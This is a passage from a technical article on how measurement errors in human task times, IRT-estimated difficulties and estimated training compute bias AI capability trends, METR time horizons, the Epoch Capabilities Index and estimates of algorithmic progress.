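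Most of Barry's figures were also within METR's uncertainty intervals. He made the comparison just after METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, when the intervals were very wide. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Barry said he was still writing up a standalone version. In his later note for METR, he listed Bayesian modeling of the noise as future work and thought that more complex statistical models were fairly unlikely to move the results outside METR's intervals.

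Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, built the timing layer that Moss had left out and posted the results and code in a comment on the same discussion. Separating timing noise from real differences in difficulty requires repeated measurements, which Korenblit found in METR's public repository as individual baseline attempts. Moss had thought that METR published only the average baseline time for each task.

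Korenblit compared three distributions for the spread of baseline times, using a leave-one-out score on which higher (less negative) is better:

| Distribution of timing noise | Score |
|---|---|
| Student-t on log times | −1097.5 |
| Log-normal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull | −1219.3 |

Student-t noise resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails. Moss suggested the Weibull distribution, which has a natural interpretation in terms of failure rates. But on a log scale, the Weibull always has its longer tail on the fast side, while METR's baselines have theirs on the slow side. The Student-t is symmetric, so it doesn't capture that skew either. A skewed distribution with heavy tails might fit better than either.

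Heavy-tailed noise reduces how much one unusual person affects the estimate. Suppose three people take 2 hours, 2.5 hours and 20 hours on a task. A model with log-normal noise would estimate the geometric mean, 4.6 hours, apart from shrinkage. A model with Student-t noise treats the 20 hours as a probable outlier and can give an estimate below three hours.

Korenblit also widened the prior for the noise in researchers' estimates, from a log standard deviation of 0.8 to about 1.25, and reported that this changed little. This is somewhat surprising because, if nearly all of Barry's SIMEX correction for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from estimated times, the same change in the assumed noise would increase the reduction in its 50% horizon from 23% to 47%. The tasks with both kinds of measurement may have determined the noise so well that the prior hardly mattered. Most of the AI models in Korenblit's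 analysis may also have had horizons too short for the estimated tasks to matter. The comment doesn't give horizons under the two priors, so we can't tell from it how sensitive the strongest AI models' horizons are to the prior.

Finally, Korenblit fitted a trend with a single bend, which Moss had wanted to try near the release of o1. The bend came in early 2024, when the slope of ability against time rose from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit combined this trend with the straight line to get the best predictions, the bent trend got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", since the two fit almost equally well. Adding the timing layer didn't resolve Moss's uncertainty about the shape of the trend.

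### Checking the result

Evaluators should first vary the priors that the data can't correct. In the invented suite with one recorded time per task, fixing the timing noise at 0.8, 1.05 or 1.3 gives the stronger AI model a 50% horizon of 5.4, 4.0 or 2.7 hours, respectively. If METR's horizons varied this much, METR should publish the range instead of a single posterior. This test matters most for the noise in long estimates, followed by the systematic bias $a$ and the choice between classical and Berkson error.

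A posterior predictive check uses the fitted statistical model to simulate new data and compares them with the real data. Useful comparisons include how often all of an AI model's runs on a task agree, how many baselines are extremely slow, and how success differs between estimated and baselined tasks of the same recorded length. For example, if simulations with log-normal noise almost never produce baselines as slow as the slowest in METR's data, the timing layer needs heavier tails. But this check can't detect a wrong split between timing noise and real differences in difficulty, because the two accounts in the table above predict the same data.

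As with SIMEX, the evaluator can test that split by simulating suites with known true times. The simulated suites should have METR's mix of AI models and its actual pattern of measurements, including the 66 tasks without usable baselines. The evaluator then fits the Bayesian model to many such suites and counts how often the 95% intervals contain the true horizons. If they do about 95% of the time when the priors are right but only 60% of the time when the simulated noise is larger than the priors assume, the intervals depend too heavily on the priors.

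The most direct test of the model uses real human times. METR could hide the baselines of some tasks, predict them from the estimates and AI results, and count how many fall inside their predicted intervals. It could then repeat the predictions without the AI results. If the predictions are more accurate with the AI results, METR would be justified in using those results to revise doubtful times. For tasks above eight hours, METR would first have to collect the baselines.

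## When the axis is difficulty estimated from AI results

Because human times for long tasks are scarce, some researchers replace them on the horizontal axis with difficulties inferred from which AI models succeed on each task, using item response theory (IRT). These difficulties also contain errors, but the errors follow a different pattern from those in human times and can make a capability curve too steep instead of too flat.

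### Tasks that every AI model fails

A task's difficulty is easiest to estimate when AI models succeed on it about half the time. If we know the AI models' abilities and the task's discrimination $a_j$, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly

$$\text{SE}(b_j) \approx \frac{1}{a_j\sqrt{\sum_i P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is AI model $i$'s chance of success. Suppose 20 equally able AI models each try a task once, and $a_j$ is 1. If each has a 50% chance, the standard error is 0.45. If each has a 2% chance, it is 1.6.

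If all 20 AI models fail a task, the results put almost no upper limit on its difficulty. All 20 would fail 38% of the time if the difficulty were three units above their ability, and almost always if it were ten units above. Twenty failures are therefore only 2.6 times as probable on the much harder task, so the difficulty estimate comes mostly from the prior. The estimate also depends mostly on the prior when every model solves a task, because the results then put almost no lower limit on its difficulty.

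Liu and colleagues' BRIDGE method uses AI results to infer how long tasks take humans. When they applied it to Cybench, a set of security challenges, they left out every challenge that no AI model had solved, because they considered the difficulty estimates for those challenges unreliable. This is sensible, but it means their accuracy figures for Cybench apply only to challenges that at least one of the AI models they tested had solved.

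The choice of AI models matters for the same reason. BRIDGE's results on METR's tasks come from 14 AI models. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Nearly all 14 fail on tasks of eight hours or more, so the difficulty estimates for those tasks are weak, but BRIDGE also needs those tasks to convert high difficulties into hours.

The data linking other benchmarks to METR's hours are also sparse. Six of the 14 AI models also had results on SWE-bench Verified, one had results on Cybench, and none had results on MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) or GDPval (office work). The difficulties on MLE-bench and GDPval therefore connect to METR's hours only through other AI models that attempted SWE-bench Verified or Cybench. More than 100 of the test-takers are coding agents from the SWE-bench leaderboard, many of them built on the same few AI models. Treating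 these agents as independent would make the difficulties look more certain than they are.

Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the possible combinations of AI model and task. To test whether the gaps mattered, they deleted up to 70% of the results at random and re-estimated the difficulties. The new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, so the ordering doesn't depend on a few results. But the real gaps aren't random, since whole benchmarks have no results for whole groups of AI models. A rank correlation also stays the same when one end of the scale is stretched or compressed, so this test can't rule out that kind of error.

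### Using the same results twice

Suppose ten equally able AI models try many equally hard tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. By luck, about 17% of the tasks will have three successes or fewer, and another 17% will have seven or more. An evaluator who estimates difficulty from these results will call the first group hard and the second easy. If the evaluator then plots the same results against estimated difficulty, the curve will look steep, falling from 74% success on the "easy" tasks to 26% on the "hard" ones, even though the tasks are equally hard.

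An eleventh AI model of the same ability would succeed on half of each group. The errors in difficulty are unrelated to this model's results, so they act like classical error and flatten its curve. The same difficulty estimates can therefore give a curve that is too steep for the AI models used to produce them and too flat for a new one.

Using posterior means as the difficulty estimates reduces the flattening. The prior pulls extreme results back towards the average, and if the prior is right, the true difficulties scatter around the estimates. This is Berkson error, which flattens the curve only slightly. In the example, the posterior mean would be about the same for every task, so the evaluator wouldn't see hard and easy groups.

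### Carrying the uncertainty through

An evaluator who treats estimated difficulties as exact will also report intervals that are too narrow. Suppose a new AI model succeeds on half of 25 hard tasks. With exact difficulties and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of its ability is 0.40. If each difficulty has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error rises only to 0.43, because the errors mostly average out. If all 25 difficulties share a single error with that same standard deviation, the standard error rises to 0.89.

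Difficulty estimates for hard tasks are likely to share errors, because only a few strong AI models solve those tasks. If the evaluator overestimates those models' abilities, every hard task will seem harder than it is, and the next AI model that solves some of them will get too much credit.

One remedy is to estimate difficulties and abilities together in a Bayesian model, so that the interval for each ability includes the uncertainty in the difficulties. Another is to draw many sets of difficulties from the posterior and refit the capability curve to each set. The variance of the final estimate is then roughly the average variance within the fits plus the variance between them. The difficulties in each set must be drawn together, because drawing them separately would lose the errors they share. The posterior must also be based on the results of the AI model under test, or the curve flattens,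 as it does when an evaluator draws human times from the timing data alone.

The third remedy is to use one set of AI models to estimate the difficulties and another to draw the curve. This removes the circularity, and it causes little flattening of the curve if the difficulty estimates are posterior means. Evaluators will usually want to calibrate with older AI models and test new ones, but the older models' results can't give good difficulty estimates for the tasks that matter most. Splitting AI models of similar strength into two groups works better, although each group then has fewer results.

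### Converting difficulty into hours

To convert difficulty into human time, Liu and colleagues first fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the results from all the benchmarks. They counted an AI model as successful on a METR task if it succeeded in at least half its runs. They then regressed the logarithm of human time on difficulty, which gave their factor of 2.26 per unit of difficulty, with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

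A regression in the other direction would give a different answer. Let $r$ be the correlation between difficulty $b$ and log human time, and let $s_b$ and $s_t$ be their standard deviations. The slope of log time on difficulty is $r s_t/s_b$. The slope of difficulty on log time is $r s_b/s_t$, and turning that line around to read off time gives $s_t/(r s_b)$. The second conversion is steeper than the first by a factor of $1/r^2$, or $1/R^2$:

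$$\frac{\log 2.26}{0.81} = \log 2.74$$

Both lines pass through the average task but diverge quickly on either side of it. A task three units harder than average corresponds to 11.5 times the typical human time on the first line ($2.26^3$) and 20.5 times on the second ($2.74^3$).

The two lines have different uses. Tasks that are extremely hard for AI models are often hard for reasons besides the time they take humans, so their average human time is less extreme than their difficulty. Using 2.26 accounts for this, so it is the right choice for estimating the human time of new tasks from their difficulty, provided the tasks resemble METR's.

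A time horizon is a task length, so estimating it requires the other line, which gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The horizon is the length at which that average equals the AI model's ability. Going from length to difficulty gives 2.74. Nguyen and Fithian do this, while Liu and colleagues use their 2.26 line for both horizons and individual tasks.

| Question | Regression | Time per unit | Three units above average |
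|---|---|---|---|
| How long would this task take a person? | log time on difficulty | 2.26 times | 11.5 times |
| At what task length does this AI model succeed half the time? | difficulty on log time, turned around | 2.74 times | 20.5 times |

The direction of the regression could explain much of the gap between BRIDGE's and METR's time horizons. BRIDGE puts the horizon of its best AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly two hours. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite, with a very wide interval. If the typical METR task takes about five minutes, reversing BRIDGE's regression would raise its estimate from two hours to a little over four. It would also shorten BRIDGE's doubling time from about six months to 4.9. BRIDGE's agreement with METR's trend therefore depends partly on which direction is used.

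Neither factor is exactly right for horizons in true time. Noise in the recorded times flattens the regression of difficulty on log time by the reliability ratio $\kappa$, so inverting that regression overstates the factor by which time grows per unit of difficulty. If $\kappa$ were 0.91, roughly its value if every time in a suite as varied as METR's were an estimate, the corrected factor would be 2.50, and three units above average would correspond to about 16 times the typical length. Most of the original suite's times came from baselines, so the correction should be smaller.

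#### How well do the inferred times match human ones?

Liu and colleagues compared the times BRIDGE inferred with annotators' time bands for SWE-bench Verified and with first-solve times for Cybench. On both, BRIDGE's estimates were better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time, with an $R^2$ of 0.45. Both figures can be true only if a few estimates were far off, or if most of the challenges were so similar in length that guessing a middle value for every one would have worked nearly as well.

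Both checks also measure human time differently from METR, because first-solve times come from the fastest team and the SWE-bench bands are estimates for someone familiar with the code. BRIDGE places most SWE-bench tasks between one minute and one hour, peaking at 4 to 15 minutes. If these times match the annotators' bands well, they may be too short as estimates of METR-style baselines. Three of the four repairs that METR timed from the shortest band took longer than the band allows.

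### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

A straight line also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in analyzing 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler statistical model uses one flexible curve for all the AI models, and the curve can only rise. Their fuller one, an explanatory IRT model, also lets each task and family deviate from the curve.

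Because the curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, a slight improvement in an AI model can greatly increase its measured horizon in this range. The same applies to 80% horizons, which fall in this range for many AI models with much longer 50% horizons. For example, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes.

Both flexible models predicted held-out task families better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's scores, which combined four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and a straight line fits their successes badly. For some of these six, the new 50% horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. The fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch has little effect on current 50% horizons.

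#### Could timing noise have produced it?

Noise in the recorded times flattens the whole curve somewhat, but it flattens it most where recorded times bunch together. Let $g(w)$ be the average true log time of tasks with recorded log time $w$, and let $f(w)$ be the density of recorded log times. For normal noise with variance $s^2$,

$$g'(w) = 1 + s^2\,\frac{d^2}{dw^2}\log f(w)$$

If the recorded times follow a bell curve, this equals $\kappa$ everywhere. It falls to zero only where the recorded times are no more spread out than noise alone would make them, so the tasks there all have about the same true length.

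Noise could explain the entire flat stretch only if most of its tasks actually took people about eight minutes and timing errors spread their measured times from two to 30 minutes. That requires errors of up to a factor of four in both directions. Errors that large are common in researchers' estimates and sometimes occur in single baselines, but they should be very rare for a task with four baselines. Ordinary differences between baseliners are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

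Time spent reading instructions and working out how to submit is a more plausible contributor, since it often took up between a quarter and three quarters of a short baseline. If two tasks each involve five minutes of real work, but reading and submission take up a quarter of the total time on one and three quarters on the other, their recorded times would be 6.7 and 20 minutes. An AI model reads instructions in seconds, so the two tasks could be equally hard for it. Collecting more baselines wouldn't remove this error.

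METR could test this by timing the reading separately and refitting the curve to the remaining time. It could also refit the curve using only tasks with several baselines. If the stretch stayed flat in both cases, it would reflect a real feature of the tasks.

#### Ability without human times

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their IRT model, without converting the abilities into time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's log horizons as closely as possible, the two agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the IRT model's own horizons did. In practice, METR's graph seems to show a general ability score on an axis labeled in hours.

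This limits how much timing errors can distort the graph. The relative spacing of the AI models comes almost entirely from their successes and failures, and human times mainly determine how many hours each step in ability corresponds to. But that conversion also sets the doubling time, and because it was chosen to best match METR's horizons, the agreement can't show that it is right. The $R^2$ of 0.996 also covers AI models from GPT-2 onwards. If their log horizons have a standard deviation of about four doublings, individual horizons still typically differ from METR's by nearly 20%.

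### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to whole benchmarks and doesn't use human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) fits the two-parameter IRT formula to average scores, giving each AI model a capability and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty and a slope $\alpha_b$. Results from AI models tested on several benchmarks put the benchmarks on one scale, so the index can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

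That version used least squares to find a single best value for each quantity. For error bars, Ho and colleagues measured how far they could move a capability or difficulty before the fit became 5% worse. This shows which values the data determine poorly, but a 5% loss of fit doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The error bars were largest for the hardest benchmarks. Most AI models scored near zero on those benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues thought the estimated difficulties were probably somewhat too high.

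Errors like these can affect conclusions about the pace of progress. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that capability growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with steady growth, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. More noise in the scores also delayed detection of real accelerations more than any other factor they varied.

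#### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the aim was better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models. Barry, who wrote METR's note on SIMEX, now leads Epoch AI's work on the index. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

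Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly, which gives each a posterior distribution. The 90% interval for an AI model's capability therefore includes the uncertainty about how hard its benchmarks were. Joint estimation also improves comparisons between two AI models that took the same benchmarks, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both capability estimates in the same direction and largely cancels out in the difference.

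The priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so a benchmark that nobody does well on can get a wide interval. To be included, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends say little about capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* works out how precisely one score determines an AI model's place on the index. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise for this. With Epoch AI's formula for the noise, the standard error from a single score is about

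$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise at a score of 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If its noise were 0.1, a score near 50% would determine capability to within about two points, and a score near 99% to within about ten. The same formula gives the precision with which one AI model of known capability determines a benchmark's difficulty.

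The fit also can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the index is sensitive to this choice. ARC-AGI's difficulty is about 145, so a perfect score recorded as 99.9% would by itself suggest a capability of 178, compared with 167 if it were recorded as 99%. The other benchmarks reduce the effect, but an evaluator should still try several cutoffs.

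Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and the intervals for other AI models describe their positions relative to the anchors. An error in the estimated distance between the anchors has a larger effect on the scores of AI models farther from them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which would move by more than two points if that distance were off by 10%.

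#### More than one kind of difficulty

A joint fit can still give misleading intervals if a single difficulty scale is wrong for the data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds groups of people as test-takers. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of the benchmarks fits both. A version of the index with four kinds of skill predicted held-out scores much better than a version with a single scale.

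Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs of the four-skill fit gave different results. The runs agreed on the four skills only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. An interval calculated from one run would not have included this uncertainty.

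Difficulty estimates depend heavily on which AI models were tested. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the skill for older question-answering benchmarks had no results from AI models released after mid-2024, so the positions of recent models on that skill came from the prior. The paper recommends running the old benchmarks on current AI models, and suggests giving each benchmark a maximum achievable score. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, even a perfect AI model will score only about 95%, and a fit without a maximum will overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

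## When the axis is estimated training compute

Researchers usually plot capability scores against training compute to learn how much of AI progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms and data. Developers of the most capable AI models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates flatten the curve, just as errors in human times do. If the fit also includes release date, the errors make algorithms appear to improve faster than they do.

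### How outsiders estimate compute

The main public source is a database that covered more than 3,700 machine learning models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, describes two main methods. The preferred one is to count the arithmetic operations. For most language models,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the AI model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. An AI model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

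The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which can do up to 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming 30% utilization, Epoch AI estimates that the training took $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

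For a closed AI model, the developer may publish none of the numbers needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI then relies on secondhand reports, comparisons with typical training runs, or guesses about which chips the developer had. It labels an estimate "confident" if the 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if it extends a factor of 10, and "speculative" if it extends a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative, so the top of the range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

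These grades are only a rough guide to the error in compute. Each grade describes the most uncertain of three figures (compute, parameters and training data), so the compute may be better known than the grade implies. "Confident" also includes figures that developers published themselves, which should contain little error, so an evaluator who assumes the full factor of 3 for every "Confident" estimate will overcorrect.

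Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when there is almost no other information. It warns researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how scores vary with compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Otherwise, some points would lie close to the fitted curve because Epoch had used a similar curve to estimate their compute.

### Classical, Berkson and shared errors

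Assuming a value for utilization mostly causes Berkson error, because Epoch AI fills in a typical value. Relying on a rumor about the number of chips causes something closer to classical error, unless the person making the estimate discounts extreme rumors.

Compute estimates for one developer's AI models often share an error. Suppose an outsider assumes that a developer trained three models on the same amount of data, and that amount is three times too high for each model. On a logarithmic axis, all three points move right by the same distance, so a curve fitted only to those models keeps its slope. But in a comparison with other developers, this developer will appear to have used three times as much compute as it did to reach the same capability.

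The usual definition of training compute leaves out some of the compute an AI model depends on. In distillation, a developer trains a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers typically count only the small one's training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an AI model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only that 3% gives an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though DistilBERT couldn't have existed without BERT. If distillation becomes more common, recorded compute will grow more slowly than the compute that new AI models depend on, and the difference will show up in the fit as better algorithms.

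### Why a narrow range makes the error worse

A 90% range of a factor of 3 either way corresponds to a standard deviation of $\log_{10} 3 / 1.645 = 0.29$ on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Whether this matters depends on how much the AI models' true compute varies. In a broad sample with a standard deviation of 1.5 (a factor of about 30), the reliability ratio is

$$\kappa = \frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2 + 0.29^2} = 0.96$$

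Among frontier AI models alone, the standard deviation might be 0.4 (a factor of 2.5), and the same error gives a $\kappa$ of 0.66. For classical error, the three grades compare as follows:

| 90% range of the estimates | κ in a broad sample | κ among frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Factor of 31 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The frontier also has the most closed AI models, so the largest errors occur where the range is narrowest. With a $\kappa$ of 0.30, a study would find less than a third of the true effect of compute.

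This applies when the AI models really are alike in compute, for example because leading developers released them in the same year. Picking the largest AI models out of a broad sample doesn't necessarily lower the slope. If the errors are equally large throughout and everything follows a bell curve, a line fitted to the AI models with the most *recorded* compute has the same slope on average as one fitted to the whole sample. Their recorded compute still tends to be too high because of regression to the mean.

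### How the release date gets the credit

To separate compute from algorithms, researchers often fit a score to both compute and release date. Let $c$ be the base-10 logarithm of an AI model's true compute, $t$ its release date in years, and $y$ its score on a scale where progress is linear:

$$y = bc + gt$$

Here $b$ is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and $g$ is the yearly improvement at constant compute. A year of algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{g/b}$.

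Suppose $b$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.3. Algorithms then improve by a factor of $10^{0.3} = 2.0$ per year, so developers need half as much compute each year for the same score. Suppose also that compute grows by $r = 0.6$ orders of magnitude a year, and that AI models are scattered around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.6. This growth rate is realistic, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth of 4.1 times a year for notable AI models, or 0.61 orders of magnitude.

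Now replace true compute with an estimate $w$ that has a classical error of standard deviation 0.29. Someone who knows both $w$ and the release date should guess that true compute lies between $w$ and the trend for that date:

$$E[c \mid w, t] = rt + \kappa_t(w - rt), \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.29^2} = 0.81$$

Here $\kappa_t$ is the reliability ratio among AI models released at the same time. Substituting this guess into the equation for $y$ gives

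$$E[y \mid w, t] = b\kappa_t\,w + \big[\,g + (1-\kappa_t)\,br\,\big]\,t$$

The reported effect of compute is 0.81 instead of 1, and the reported effect of a year is $0.3 + 0.19 \times 0.6 \approx 0.41$ instead of 0.3. The date is itself a clue to how much compute an AI model really used, so when the compute estimates are noisy, the fitted effect of the date includes part of the effect of compute.

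| | Compute known exactly | 90% range of a factor of 3 | 90% range of a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of tenfold compute | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Effect of one year | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Apparent algorithmic progress | 2.0 times a year | 3.2 times a year | 17 times a year |

Algorithmic progress is the ratio of the two effects, and it rises so fast because the error raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. The fitted total improvement is still correct, at 0.9 per year in every column. Compute's true share of that total is two thirds, but its estimated share is 54% in the second column and 33% in the third.

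Even ten years of data wouldn't solve this problem, because most of the variation in compute would come from the trend over time, which the date already captures. Only differences in compute between AI models of similar date help separate the effects of compute and date. Berkson error does much less harm. If true compute scatters evenly around its estimate at every date, the estimates of both effects are right on average.

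### What studies of compute and date have done

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on the model's parameter count, training data and publication date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year.

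The study did not correct for errors in parameters or data. When a paper didn't state the number of parameters, the number came from earlier AI models or other papers, or was worked out from the design. The study's interval comes from resampling the AI models, which doesn't remove the errors in the figures. But the sample does cover a wide range. Of the AI models with known compute, 80% lie between about $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 orders of magnitude.

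They tested how much the definition of training data matters. Counting repeated passes over the same text shortened the halving time to 3.5 months, an 11-fold improvement per year, but required dropping around 90 models with an unknown number of passes. Keeping those models and assuming a single pass gave a halving time of 9.1 months. The intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be chance, but filling in missing inputs is not harmless.

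#### Benchmark scores and guessed compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Shared algorithmic progress between the first and last periods raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would.

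They calculated compute as $6ND$, using published figures where they could. For 16 AI models, mostly large closed ones, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as substantially uncertain. They didn't correct for the error, but they repeated the analysis without those 16 models and found that scaling was still the largest source of progress at the frontier.

Excluding the estimates reduces the contribution of compute to the higher score from 2.9 to 1.5 in log-odds. With the estimates included, the best AI model is GPT-4.5, whose compute is about 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period. Without them, the best is DeepSeek V3, and the increase in compute is only 80-fold.

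GPT-4.5 also looks inefficient. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, its score relative to Llama 2 70B is 1.3 log-odds lower than the fit predicts. A 44-fold overestimate of its compute would produce this gap. GPT-4.5 may actually be inefficient, but its compute estimate is the highest in the sample, and the highest estimate is more likely than most to be too high.

The same problem affects reported differences in efficiency within a developer. Mertens and colleagues found that AI models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. If 90% of the compute estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true values, the errors would create at least a 5.5-fold gap even if all the models were equally efficient. If 90% were only within a factor of 10, the gap would be at least 36-fold. The true errors should be much smaller than in the factor-of-10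 case, because most of the sample has published parameters and data.

At the other end of the scale, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, ending with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by trimming and distilling a model with 15 billion parameters. The compute recorded for Minitron 4B corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so it leaves out the training of the larger model.

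There is also a hint of the shift in credit from compute to date. Among the 122 AI models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.89 to the log-odds, and being from the last period rather than the first added 0.31. In the half with the most compute, the figures were 0.47 and 0.80. Taken literally, these figures imply shared algorithmic progress of 2.2-fold in the whole group and 51-fold in the larger half. Noisier compute estimates for the largest AI models would have this effect, and the larger half contains all the group's models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

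However, diminishing returns to compute would also lower the slope. If growing secrecy had made the estimates noisier over time, we would expect the effect of compute to shrink in later periods. Instead, it rose from 0.64 to 0.80, although the change wasn't statistically significant and most of the models in the sample are open.

#### Taking the slope from AI models with known compute

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues avoided much of the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They fitted capability to compute within three families of Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Meta published the parameters and training data, so the compute is well known. An error shared by a whole family also wouldn't change the slope of its fit. They then used that slope to subtract the effect of compute from the capabilities of frontier models and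 measured how fast the remainder rose.

This gave algorithmic progress of a factor of about 6 per year. Random errors in the compute estimates for the frontier AI models make the remainder noisier, but they don't bias its growth unless they change with the date. The intervals don't separately account for these errors. The slope is the main source of uncertainty, since the estimate is a factor of 4 per year with the Llama 2 slope and 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

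According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an alternative estimate by ordinary regression gave 20 times a year. Error in compute would bias the estimate from a regression on compute and date upward. If the true rate is 6 times a year and compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, a $\kappa_t$ of 0.73 would produce an estimate of 20. If AI models are scattered around the trend as in the invented example, $\kappa_t$ would be that low when the error in compute has a 90% range of only a factor of 4. Error of that size is plausible for a sample with many closed AI models, but it isn't the only possible explanation for the higher estimate.

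Selection is another source of bias. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers with better algorithms may choose different amounts of compute. If they use less than others in the same year, a regression overstates algorithmic progress, and if they use more, the regression understates it. Perfect compute figures wouldn't remove this bias, which could add to the effect of measurement error or hide it.

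Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also took their slope from open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They divided the growth of METR's time horizon by this slope, then subtracted the growth of compute. This gave algorithmic progress of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. They took Epoch AI's compute estimates as given, and the interval covers only uncertainty in the horizons and the slope.

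Random errors in the compute estimates shouldn't bias the result, because the calculation uses only compute's growth over time. That growth comes from a fit with compute as the outcome and the date, which is known, on the horizontal axis. Errors that change over time do bias the result. If compute really grew by a factor of five a year and the estimates showed four, the true rate of algorithmic progress would be a factor of 2.8 a year instead of the calculated 3.5.

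#### Picking the most efficient AI models

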